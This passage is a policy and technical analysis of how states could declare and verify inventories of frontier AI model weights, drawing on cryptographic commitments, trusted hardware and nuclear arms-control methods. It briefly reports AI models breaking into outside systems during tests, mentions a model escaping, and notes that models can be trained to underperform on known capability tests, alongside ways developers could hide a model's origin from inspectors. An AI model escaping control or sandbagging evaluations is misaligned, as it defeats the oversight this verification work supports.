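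The third difficulty is that AI-written text is now all over the web. If training on any of it counted, nearly every recent language model would be a distilled model, and an inspector would learn nothing from the category. A workable definition has to depend on whether the developer used another model's outputs deliberately, or on how those outputs affected the new model.

### Four rules applied to the same models

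In this example, the teacher is the one-trillion-parameter model described earlier, which was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Three other models, each with 70 billion parameters, are candidates for the list. All the numbers are illustrative.

The teacher's developer makes an in-house student by taking a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens of older text, almost none of it AI-written, and training it further on a million of the teacher's answers, each 5,000 tokens long. Another firm makes a reseller student the same way, but buys the answers from a vendor that doesn't say which model wrote them. A third firm trains a web model on 15 trillion tokens of recent web pages, 2% of them AI-written, without trying to copy another model.

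Training a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training on the million answers adds only about 2 × 10²¹. On the parties' agreed test of dangerous abilities, the teacher scores 80, both students score 70 and the web model scores 45.

| Rule for listing | In-house student | Reseller student | Web model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer knowingly used a listed teacher | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
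| More than 1% of all training text is AI-written | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Test score above 60 | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

A rule that requires developers to list a model only when they know which other model's outputs it was trained on is easy to follow. Inspectors can check an entry against the developer's training records or the logs of the model that produced the outputs, but omissions are much harder to find. The rule also gives firms a reason not to ask vendors where their training data came from, because they only have to declare what they know.

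The rule on AI-written text produces the wrong list. The million answers come to 5 billion tokens, or 0.03% of each student's training text, while the web model was accidentally trained on 300 billion AI-written tokens. Drafters could count only the text used after the main training run, which would put both students at 100%. But a firm could then get below 1% again by mixing the answers into 500 billion tokens of ordinary text, which would take about 3% more computing. Inspectors would also need all the data and a reliable way to recognise AI writing, which they don't have. Some teaching also leaves no text to count. For example, Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme so that the grades could guide another model's training.

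The computing rule is the easiest to check from outside, but it leaves out both students. Adding the teacher's computing to the student's would put the in-house student on the list, at about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but not the reseller student, because its teacher is unknown.

Only the capability test identifies the two models that matter here, and it works without knowing how the developer made them. An inspector with access to the weights can repeat it. But a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test, and a student model built for one narrow task may be dangerous in a way that a general test doesn't measure. Somebody also has to decide which models to test, because no inspectorate could examine every small model in a country.

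The rules would therefore work better in combination. Every model trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP in total, including the computing behind its starting weights, would be tested, and those above the score would be listed whatever their origin. Developers would also submit smaller models they had knowingly trained on a listed model's outputs, and would name any teacher they knew of. All three models in the example would be tested, and both students would be listed. The rules would still miss a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on bought transcripts, so how low to set the threshold depends on how much harm a model that small could do.

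## How companies and states would compile the inventory

Once governments had agreed which models belong on the list, each company would have to find them among its files. Few could do this from a single database. Engineers keep records to schedule chips, pay bills or restore lost data, and each kind of record covers only some of the weights. The developer in the earlier example, with 67 full sets of weights from one training project, would probably need six kinds of record to find them all.

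### Finding the weights inside a company

The log of training jobs is the best place to start. When a team asks for chips, the scheduling software records who asked, how many chips the job received, how long it ran and usually where it saved its results. An analyst can estimate the computing from this:

FLOP = chips × seconds × operations per second that each chip achieves in practice.

If 8,700 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds), they perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total for the example model. Sorting the log by total FLOP puts the few largest jobs at the top. Fine-tuning jobs appear much lower, so the analyst has to add the computation used to train their starting weights before comparing them with a threshold.

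Many developers also have a model registry, a catalogue where engineers record each version's name, file location and parent model. It is the easiest record to turn into a declaration. But engineers tend to register a model when somebody else needs to use it, and abandoned experiments may never get an entry.

Scanning the storage systems depends less on people's diligence. A program can read the opening bytes of every file larger than, say, 1 GB, where some common formats for weights list the name and dimensions of each table of numbers. It can then count the parameters without loading the model. The program can't recognise encrypted weights, and it only covers accounts its operator knows about. Bills from cloud providers help to find other accounts, but 2 TB of storage costs only about $50 a month at common list prices, which is easy to overlook when the company spends millions on chips.

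Backup catalogues may reveal weights that an engineer deleted months ago, because the backup copy remains until it expires. For the clusters that serve customers, deployment records show which version each server loads, but not whether a server that the company has switched off still has weights on its disks.

Analysts then have to match these records. Copies of a file are easy to group by their hashes. If two sites store the same weights in pieces of different sizes, a program has to reassemble the pieces, put the tables in a fixed order and compute one hash for the whole set. Compressed versions won't match, so analysts have to trace them to the original weights through the job that made them.

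The matching should work in both directions, linking every set of weights on disk to the job that produced it and every large job to either surviving weights or a record of their deletion. Suppose the example developer's registry contains 41 of its 67 sets: the final base model, the 30 post-trained versions, the six compressed versions and four of the ten merged models. Analysts find the 20 checkpoints from the main run through the job log and five more merged models through a storage scan. The last merged model is on a researcher's workstation, which the scan didn't cover. It can't be traced from a training job either, so the company will learn about it only if the researcher remembers it when asked.

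Missing one merged model would rarely matter, since the declaration might only state how many there are. But an extra copy of the base model on the same workstation would be just as hard to find.

For each set of weights, the company also has to list an owner, the locations and the people with access. The people with access are the hardest to list correctly. A folder's settings may list a team of 12, but the storage system's administrators can often open it too, and so can anyone who controls an automated program with permission to read it. If the company encrypts the files, it also needs to know who can use the key.

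Compiling the inventory could take weeks, and files would keep changing in the meantime. A company could record the contents of every storage system at midnight on the day the agreement takes effect, then declare what existed at that moment, including anything it later deleted.

The ledger below shows part of the result for an invented company. Every name and number in it is made up.

| Entry | Weights | Owner | Locations | People with access | Found through |
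|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-01 | Kestrel 4, final base model | US parent company | Iowa; backup in Ireland | 14 | Model registry |
| K-02 | Kestrel 4, checkpoint from day 60 | US parent company | Iowa | 9 | Training job log |
| K-03 | Kestrel 4, chat version, compressed | US parent company | 500 server copies in Iowa, Ireland and Japan | 41 | Deployment records |
| K-04 | Kestrel 4, variant for a bank | US parent company; bank has a licence | Bank's servers in Germany | 6, plus unknown number at the bank | Cloud bill from the set-up work |
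| K-05 | Kestrel 4, merged research version | UK subsidiary | One workstation in London | 1 | Staff questionnaire |
| J-01 | Kestrel 3, chat version, withdrawn from sale | US parent company | Backup tapes in Nevada | 4 | Backup catalogue |

The company has to ask the bank who can read K-04, and the bank may not answer in time. A company might keep a withdrawn model to compare it with newer ones or to repeat an old experiment. No customer has used J-01 since the company withdrew it, but anyone who obtained the tapes could still run it, so it should stay on the list until the company has deleted every copy, including backups.

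### Records that companies already have to keep

The European Union comes closest to requiring companies to keep such an inventory. Companies can sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*.

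In the English text of that chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories agree to keep "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored". The commitment covers "unreleased" parameters. This seems to include models that customers can pay to use but can't download, because the duty to protect a model lasts until the company publishes its weights or securely deletes them. The duty continues even if the company withdraws the model from sale.

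Signatories may account for their copies in some other way if it works as well and they justify the choice. They are also exempt for any model that is less capable than one whose weights are publicly available. This exemption makes sense for preventing theft, since a thief could download the better public model instead. But as public models improve, the exemption extends to older closed models whose weights are still on disk. A company might therefore stop tracking J-01 and then have to search for it when a treaty came into force.

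The chapter's other security measures would make an inventory easier to compile. Signatories set up alerts for copying weights to devices they don't manage, limit how many people have direct access, and check at least every six months who is authorised. They describe their security to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and explain how far it follows guidance such as RAND's report on securing model weights. A developer that keeps its weights in a few controlled places has fewer sites to guard and list.

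The registry stays inside the company. The AI Office receives a report that describes the security measures and the versions on the market or in use, but the report doesn't have to list devices. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also requires signatories to report the theft of weights within five days of learning that their model was involved. A registry can help investigators work out which site the stolen copy came from, though it won't reveal a theft by itself.

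The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about model security. The requests are binding, and companies can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office could presumably use such a request to ask for a registry. The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab 48.

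The AI Office's authority over models that aren't yet on the market is less clear. After OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during tests, the Commission asked both companies for details. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts think the Act doesn't cover such tests, while a Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Signatories also promise to protect their models during development, but it is uncertain whether the AI Office could enforce that promise for a model its developer never sells in Europe.

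President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) told the US Commerce Department to make companies developing powerful models that could threaten security report who owned and possessed the weights and how they protected them. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

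The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would have had to email BIS if it was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, acquiring a very large computing cluster, or planning to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent it questions, including some about who owned and possessed model weights, and the company would have had 30 days to reply. If BIS found an answer incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to correct it.

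BIS thought that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and estimated that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reporting. That is about 330 hours for each of 15 companies, or two months' work for one person. BIS probably expected companies to answer from records they already had rather than search every disk.

The proposal also had a gap for anyone who held weights they had not trained. A firm that bought a finished model and ran it on a smaller cluster would have had nothing to report, so it would never have been asked about possession. The proposed procedure did not include inspections, although the law behind it, the Defense Production Act, allows the government to inspect companies' records and premises. Companies' answers would have been confidential unless the president decided that withholding them harmed national defence.

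The system never took effect. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code, and Baker McKenzie's *AI tug-of-war* confirms that BIS had not issued a final rule by then. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that a later Trump order provides for classified tests of models' hacking abilities, which officials will use to decide what counts as a "covered frontier model". Such tests could help a government choose which models to ask about, but it would still have to find out where their weights were.

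### From company returns to a national declaration

The government agency that collected the companies' returns would need them all on the same form and for the same date. It would then have to remove duplicates, because a developer, its cloud provider and a customer might each report the same weights. If they all computed the hash of the weights in the same way, the agency could see that there was one set in three places. But if the customer had compressed its copy, the hash would differ, and the agency would count a second set unless the customer named the original.

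The combined list would be valuable to thieves because it would show where to find every frontier model in the country. BIS described the information it wanted to collect as "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to store it. Companies could keep the detailed locations themselves and give the government only a sealed version.

Military and intelligence holdings would be harder to add. Armed forces may run models on networks with no outside connection, and the civilian agency that compiles the list may not be allowed to know about those models. A defence ministry would probably have to make its own list and give it directly to whoever signs the national declaration. Models held by companies that supply the military could also be left out. Under the EU's code, companies may remove parts of their reports to the AI Office if national security law requires it. If a treaty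 allowed something similar, the company and the ministry might each assume that the other had declared a model.

BIS's definition of a company included universities and research centres. Hardly any university could afford to train a frontier model, but a university laboratory might receive one from a company for research. Copies of the model could be hard to trace if research groups bought their own storage or students took files when they left. If the university trained a variant on a national supercomputer, another institution would have the job log.

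The agency would need enough technical staff to notice when a return looked wrong. NTIA warned in its *Recommendations*, written while Biden's order was in force, that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks from such models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's security chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, though they expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Those staff would have many other duties, but a national inventory would also need people to deal with the armed forces and universities.

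### Weights owned in one country and stored in another

Several entries in the ledger concern more than one country. K-01 belongs to an American company and has a backup in Ireland. If only the owner's government had to declare the backup, the Irish government could be unaware that a frontier model was stored on its territory. If the host government had to declare it instead, Irish officials might have to list encrypted files whose key was in the United States, and the list would omit any copies stored in countries outside the agreement.

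Coverage under the BIS proposal depended mostly on the owner. The proposal covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law and their foreign branches, and any individual in the United States. A branch is legally part of its parent company, but a foreign subsidiary is a separate company under another country's law. K-05, which belongs to the British subsidiary, would therefore seem to fall outside the proposal unless the American parent also possessed the weights.

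Requiring both governments to declare would be safer. The owner's government would list each set of weights and all its locations, and the host's would list the sites on its territory and the weights that customers said they stored there. A verifier who found the Irish backup in only one of the two declarations could ask about it. This would catch some clerical mistakes, but the two lists wouldn't be fully independent. If the cloud provider can't read its customers' encrypted files, Ireland's entry would also depend on what the American company says.

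Ownership also does not always show who controls a model. The developer still owns K-04, but the German bank can copy it. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report both ownership and possession, and a treaty should do the same. A company could also store half of a model's files in one country and half in another, so that neither hosted the whole model. So that such a model is still declared, the agreement could require an entry from any party in whose territory someone can assemble and decrypt all the pieces.

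Export licences could provide a separate record of weights that leave a country. In January 2025, the United States introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The export rules gave these weights their own classification, 4E091, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But on 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Under the government's published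 plan, that rule would have rescinded parts of the 2025 framework and replaced it with a simpler one.

### Omissions that nobody intended

A company that buys a start-up may also acquire cloud accounts that only the founders knew about. When a researcher leaves, the IT department may archive their files without checking what they contain. Some storage services can copy data to another region automatically, so a company may unknowingly list the wrong locations if an engineer turned this on years ago.

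Checkpoints from failed training runs are also easy to miss. An analyst who sees that a job crashed on day 70 might assume it produced no model and overlook the checkpoint from day 69.

Other omissions come from miscounting operations. AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. BIS specified that this counts as two operations. A company that counted it as one would record a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations as 8 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that the run was below the threshold.

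Chip monitoring may not reveal a forgotten model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) designs its checks for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, whereas a file on an old disk uses none. If an inspector later found that file, the company would have to show that it had overlooked the file rather than hidden it. A record of the company's search would help, including which accounts it covered and which training jobs the company couldn't match to any weights. If the file was in an account missing from that record, an inspector might believe it was an honest mistake, but a company could also omit an account on purpose to hide a model.

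## How entries can be filed in secret and checked for truth

To check an entry like K-01 in the ledger above, an inspector needs to know what the model is, which sites hold it and who can open the files. A thief would want the same facts, and a rival state could use them to plan a break-in, bribe one of the 14 people with access or sabotage the building. Even a list of model names might tell competitors about models that a company hasn't announced. If the agreement collapsed a month after the baseline declaration, the other side would still have the list.

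Governments with nuclear weapons also need a way to declare their warheads in secret and still have the declarations checked. Several researchers have proposed that a state file its whole declaration in sealed form on the first day and open it piece by piece. The state can't change the declaration after filing it, and the verifier can read only the pieces that have been opened.

### Sealing one entry

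A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used American standard, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing one bit of a 2 TB file produces an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

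A ledger entry is so short that its hash alone wouldn't keep it secret. Suppose an entry consists of a model's name and a site, and a foreign intelligence agency has lists of 10,000 plausible names and 10,000 data centres. There are 10⁸ possible entries, and a laptop could hash them all within minutes to see which one matches. The declarant therefore puts a long random number, r, in front of the entry before hashing it:

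commitment = H(r ‖ entry),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". If r has 256 bits, the agency would also have to guess which of about 10⁷⁷ values the declarant chose. To open the commitment, the declarant hands over r and the entry, and the verifier repeats the calculation.

Requiring each entry to include a hash of the model's weights would help with padding under a freeze, where parties want to list models they haven't trained yet. A declarant would need the weights to compute the hash. It could make up a hash, but it could never train a model to match it. It could also list an early checkpoint and keep training, but the finished model would have a different hash and would count as new.

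### A thousand entries under one root

A state with a thousand entries could send a commitment for each one, or use a Merkle tree to combine the commitments into one number. With the tree, it can still open any entry separately.

The declarant first adds 24 sealed blanks to bring the total to 1,024, which is 2¹⁰. It then joins the commitments in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 512 hashes. Pairing and hashing those gives 256, and after ten rounds one hash is left, the root. The declarant files only the root, which is 32 bytes.

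Suppose the verifier later asks for entry 613. The declarant sends the entry, its random number and ten other hashes (320 bytes in total), one from each round. The verifier computes the commitment, joins it to the first of the ten hashes, hashes the pair, joins the result to the second, and so on. If the tenth result equals the root, entry 613 was in the declaration from the start and nobody has changed it. The ten hashes reveal nothing about the contents of the other 999 entries.

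A dishonest declarant could exploit a tree with many blanks by filing one entry that puts a model in Iowa and another that puts the same model in Nevada, then opening whichever suits it during an inspection. To prevent this, the rules have to give each item exactly one possible place in the tree.

### How arms control researchers would use the seal

The United States spent years asking Russia for an inventory of its warheads. According to the US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), the United States presented a draft agreement in June 1995 for a confidential exchange of stockpile data, but Russia declined to discuss it and showed no interest in another draft in 2000. The report describes a "chicken-and-egg" dilemma in which states won't exchange detailed data until they trust each other, but they need the data to build that trust.

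The Council suggested that states exchange complete declarations early but seal each warhead's record separately. A record would contain the serial number, type, date of assembly, status and location, along with random characters to prevent guessing. The other side could ask to open a few records at random, or all those for one base, and visit to check them. A state that wanted to hide the size of its arsenal could add dummy records. Each state would have to decide whether to tell the truth before it knew which records the other side would ask to open.

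*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) develops this idea for North Korea. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites, which North Korea could see as giving it a target list for an attack. Under the proposed scheme, North Korea would hand over only the root of a Merkle tree, which its diplomats could bring to the talks on a piece of paper.

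They lay a grid over the map of North Korea, spaced one minute of latitude and longitude apart. This gives 151,200 points, each with its own place in the tree, though they expected only 100 to 200 sites. Every point gets a commitment, and most of these record that nothing is there. If American intelligence suspects a site, the United States can name the coordinates and North Korea must open the commitment for that point. If the site was declared, both sides can wait for a scheduled inspection. If it wasn't, a special inspection has to follow. A state that expects such challenges has a reason to make its list complete from the start.

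Philippe and colleagues also put commitments inside one another, so that a state can reveal a site in stages. The outer message contains the basic facts and the hash of an inner message with the numbers of warheads and missiles. It also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that the state made the commitment after receiving that number. An entry for model weights could work the same way. For K-01, the invented base model, the layers might be:

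| Layer | Contents | When the declarant opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | Type of model, country of owner, hash of middle layer | When the verifier selects the entry |
| Middle | Name, training compute, parent model, hash of the weights, hash of inner layer | Before a check of the weights |
| Inner | Sites in Iowa and Ireland, the 14 people with access | Shortly before a visit |

The grid would work about as well for data centres as for missile bases, because neither moves. It wouldn't help with a portable drive. For the weights themselves, a file's hash could replace the coordinates. An inspector who found a suspicious file would compute its hash and ask the declarant to open the place in the tree for that hash. A tree with a place for every possible hash would be far too large to build in full, but Philippe and colleagues point to other data structures that don't require stored data for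 every empty place.

Inventories also change after the first filing. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that adds a commitment to a warhead's chain whenever somebody moves, inspects or dismantles it. Each update comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that hidden data obey a rule without revealing the data. For example, a state could prove that a warhead's new location is on the permitted list without saying where it is. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023.

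A chain of this kind could also record lineage. When a company fine-tuned a listed model, the new entry would include the parent's commitment, and the company couldn't later substitute another parent.

However, the proofs apply only to what is in the database. Perry expects the American and Russian warhead databases to be accurate because a mistake could mean a lost weapon, and because foreign intelligence might notice a false record. Companies have weaker reasons to keep their model registries complete. The company in the earlier example operated without difficulty even though its registry contained only 41 of its 67 sets of weights.

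The parties would also have to agree on a hash function they all trust. The National Research Council used SHA-1 as its example in 2005, but researchers have since produced two different PDF documents with the same SHA-1 hash, as Philippe and colleagues note. A state that could produce two different declarations with the same hash could choose later which to open. Finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2ⁿᐟ² attempts for a hash of n bits. For SHA-256 that is 2¹²⁸ attempts, far beyond any computer, but a flaw in a hash function's design can make the task much easier, as it did with SHA-1. Perry therefore combines an American hash function with a Russian one, so that the seal holds as long as either is sound. An AI agreement could do the same with American and Chinese functions.

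### Serial numbers under New START

The United States and Russia have exchanged missile inventories, though openly rather than under seal. Their New START treaty took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the two sides exchanged a full database of missiles, launchers, bombers and their bases every six months, and notified each other of movements in between. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at operational bases and eight at a wider range of sites, including some the other side had stopped using.

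Every missile in the New START database had a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that a spare missile found anywhere but its listed location was therefore a violation, even if the totals added up. At an operational base, the hosts gave inspectors a list of how many warheads each missile carried before the inspectors chose which missile to look at. The hosts had to commit to their figures without knowing which missile would be checked, much as a declarant does with a sealed entry.

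The hash of a set of weights is better than a missile's serial number in one way, because nobody can put it on a different model. But a missile can be in only one place at a time, while a model can have many copies, all with the same hash. An inspector who finds K-01 in Iowa, as declared, still doesn't know whether there is another copy in Nevada.

Russia stopped supplying data under New START, and the U.S. State Department (2025) reports that the United States responded by withholding its own from March 2023. The treaty itself expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen that November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but no new limits or inspections, according to ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility*.

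A party to an AI agreement could walk away in the same way. If its entries were sealed, it would at least have revealed only the entries it had already opened. But sealing an entry doesn't guarantee that the party will open it later, so the agreement would have to treat a refusal as a violation.

### How many entries to open

Inspectors under New START looked at a few missiles each year out of hundreds. The National Research Council gives the arithmetic for this kind of sampling. If a fraction F of the entries is false and an inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is about

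P = 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ.

In the Council's example, a country declares 500 missiles with four warheads each but secretly puts eight on 100 of them. Ten random inspections would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of those 100 missiles.

For an inventory of 1,000 sets of weights with 50 false entries, checking 45 would also give about a 90% chance of finding a false one. If only one entry was false, the chance would be 4.5%, and under a deletion agreement that entry could conceal the only model that matters. An inspector who was 90% sure beforehand that the declarant was honest would be about 99% sure after 45 clean checks if the only worry was 50 false entries, but only 90.4% sure if the worry was a single false entry.

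Weights are easier to verify than missiles because a computer can do most of the checking. A server that hashes 2 GB per second needs about 17 minutes for a 2 TB model, so it could hash a thousand such models in 12 days. Once the parties had a machine they both trusted, the verifier could check every listed model and use sampling only for facts that require a visit, such as who has the keys.

If the parties do sample, neither should control which entries are checked. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, described how a state could show that it is keeping to a limit on missiles even without a treaty partner. The state would seal a declaration of which silos are empty, let a public random number generator pick some of those silos, and open them for satellites to photograph. The same generator could pick entries from an inventory of weights, but satellite photographs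 couldn't show what is stored on a disk.

### Matching a model to its entry

Suppose the declarant opens K-01 and the inspector goes to Iowa to see the weights. The inspector can't trust a file hash reported by the company's computer, because the computer could print the declared hash without reading any file.

One way round this is to hash the weights in small pieces and build a second Merkle tree from the hashes, whose root goes into the entry. A 2 TB model has two million 1 MB pieces. The inspector picks 100 at random, and the company hands them over with the hashes that connect them to the root. If the company had lost or altered 5% of the pieces, the inspector would have a 99.4% chance of noticing. The inspector would see only 0.005% of the model, which would be of little use to a thief. But this only shows that the company has access to the declared file, and its servers could be running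 something else.

Showing which weights a chip is using takes special hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that run only approved code and keep the data hidden from outsiders. Nvidia sells a version under the name Confidential Computing. In principle, the check would go like this:

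1. The chip starts up and loads only software that both parties have approved.
2. The company sends it the encrypted weights, which the chip decrypts inside the protected area.
3. The approved software computes the hash of the weights and then runs the model.
4. The chip signs a statement of the hash and the software it used, with a private key stored inside it.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the entry.

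Scher and Thiergart want such a check mainly for safety tests. A company could pass a test of dangerous abilities by submitting a weaker model than the one it sells. Requiring the chips used in the test and the chips that serve customers to report the same hash would prevent this.

The signed statement has to cover everything the chip loads, not only the main weights. Otherwise, a server could load K-01, report the right hash, and apply an undeclared adapter that makes the model good at breaking into networks. The approved software would have to refuse extra files or report their hashes too.

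All of this depends on the private key staying inside the chip, because anyone who extracted it could sign false statements on an ordinary computer. According to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper, published in March 2026, today's chip security isn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. A company that rents space in someone else's data centre may find this protection sufficient. Under an agreement between states, though, the possible cheat is a government that keeps the chips in its own buildings and has as much time and equipment as it needs to take them apart.

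The chip's maker could also have built in a way around the protections. Baker and colleagues say that before rival states could rely on these features, engineers would need a way to scan a finished chip and check that its circuits match the published design. They would also need openly published and thoroughly tested designs for secure start-up, protected computing and tamper resistance, and chip makers would have to adopt them. Some existing chips might have to be replaced. Even with trustworthy software, confirming which model a chip is running would be hard if its operator tried to disguise the work.

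Until then, the parties could run the check on a small cluster that both guard. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as work still to be done, but using one wouldn't require anyone to trust the chips in every data centre. Technicians from both sides would inspect the machines, seal the room and cut its outside connections. The company would load the weights, the cluster would compute the hash, and both sides would see the result. To test whether the company's servers use those weights, the cluster could rerun a random sample of recorded customer requests and compare the answers.

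The answers might differ slightly even if the company is honest. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and chips can round a sum differently depending on the order in which they add the numbers. The company would have to record the random numbers it used, and the parties would have to agree on how large a difference to accept. If they set the limit too high, a lightly fine-tuned variant could pass as the original.

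### Checking where a model came from

When an entry names a parent model, checking that history is harder than checking what is on a disk. Some cases are easy because the steps from parent to child can be repeated exactly. If an entry lists K-01 as the parent of a compressed version, the shared cluster can compress K-01 again with the same program and compare the hashes. It can check a merged model the same way, because averaging two sets of weights takes seconds on a few chips.

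Training is too expensive to repeat routinely, so for fine-tuned variants a verifier would look for statistical resemblance instead. The simplest test lines up the same table of numbers from both models and computes their correlation, which is 1 for identical tables and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For tables of 100 million numbers, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation further from 0 than a few ten-thousandths. If fine-tuning adds random-looking corrections a tenth as large as the original weights, the correlation is

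1 / √(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.995.

Even if the corrections were as large as the weights, it would still be about 0.71. An honest fine-tuned variant should therefore be very easy to recognise if the verifier can read both sets of weights or run the test inside a shared cluster.

A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this simple version without any training. Each layer of a typical language model contains thousands of internal units, and their order is arbitrary. If the developer shuffles the units and rearranges the neighbouring tables to match, the model gives the same answers apart from rounding, but the correlation drops to nearly zero. A better test first pairs up the units in the two models that resemble each other most. For 10,000 units with 10,000 numbers each, comparing every possible pair takes about 10¹² multiplications, which one AI chip can do in less than a second.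 The developer could respond by blending units together as well as shuffling them, and the tester would then have to look for properties that blending doesn't change.

If a verifier cannot inspect the weights, it can compare outputs. It sends both models the same prompts and counts how often their answers agree. The best prompts have no right answer, such as a request for an invented surname, because related models often give the same unusual answers. This method needs only ordinary access to the two models, but the result is harder to interpret. Unrelated models also agree often, because their developers trained them on much the same web pages. The verifier therefore needs a large set of models known to be unrelated for comparison. A developer can also change a model's answers with a little more fine-tuning.

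Small error rates add up when a verifier compares every pair of model families. An inventory of 100 families contains 4,950 pairs, so a test that wrongly reports a relationship for 1% of unrelated pairs will produce about 50 false matches. A more sensible approach would be to test only the parents that declarants name, along with any pair that other evidence makes suspicious. Resemblance also doesn't show which of two models came first. The filing dates of their commitments can help, but only for declared models.

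Neither kind of test works well on distilled models. Comparing weights can't link a student to a teacher whose weights it never shared. Comparing outputs is more likely to work, since the student learned to imitate the teacher's outputs. But a student trained only on mathematics may resemble its teacher only in mathematics, and further training on other text can weaken even that resemblance. Similar outputs also don't prove deliberate distillation, because two models may happen to have learned from the same AI-written web pages.

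### Changed files and missing entries

Shuffling defeats hashes even more thoroughly than it defeats the simple correlation test. A layer of 10,000 units can be arranged in more than 10³⁵⁰⁰⁰ orders, and each order gives a file with a different hash but practically the same behaviour. If inspectors searched a data centre's disks only for the hashes of listed models, they would miss an undeclared copy of K-01 that a company had shuffled.

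Honest companies would also produce files that don't match their entries. If an engineer converts K-01 to a new file format in March, the new file won't match the entry filed in January. The parties could reduce false alarms by agreeing on a standard format for hashing and requiring an update whenever the weights themselves change. When a file still doesn't match, the verifier could use the statistical tests to find out which listed model it resembles.

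Sealing the entries does not stop a declarant from leaving one out. A state with 1,000 frontier models can omit one, build its tree from the other 999 and add 25 blanks instead of 24. The root will look normal, and every entry the verifier opens will be genuine. A challenge would expose the omission, because the declarant would have to show that the model's place in the tree is empty, but the verifier must find the model's file before it can make that challenge.

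## How nuclear inventories are checked for omissions

Nuclear inspectors have been looking for missing entries in national inventories since the 1970s. Under a system called safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes. These countries must declare all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, but one that wanted to build a bomb secretly would have good reason to omit some. The inspectors' methods rely on physical properties of nuclear material, several of which computer files don't share.

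### The first report and the regular accounts

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) contains the standard terms for each country's agreement. A country must send an initial report of its stock as of the last day of the month in which its agreement takes effect, and must do so within 30 days of that date. If an agreement took effect on 10 April, the country would have to report its 30 April stock by 30 May.

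Inspectors then check the starting inventory. They may visit any location where the initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates there is nuclear material. They can read the operator's records, take their own measurements and samples, and test the instruments. The IAEA uses the results to build a single inventory for the whole country and updates it from later reports.

To report its nuclear material, a country divides its nuclear sites into material balance areas, zones where staff can measure what enters and leaves and count what is inside. The country reports changes in each zone within 30 days of the end of the month. After staff carry out a full count, called a physical inventory, the country has 30 days to send the resulting balance. The operator must also record the steps staff took to make the count correct and complete, much like a company's record of its search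 for model weights.

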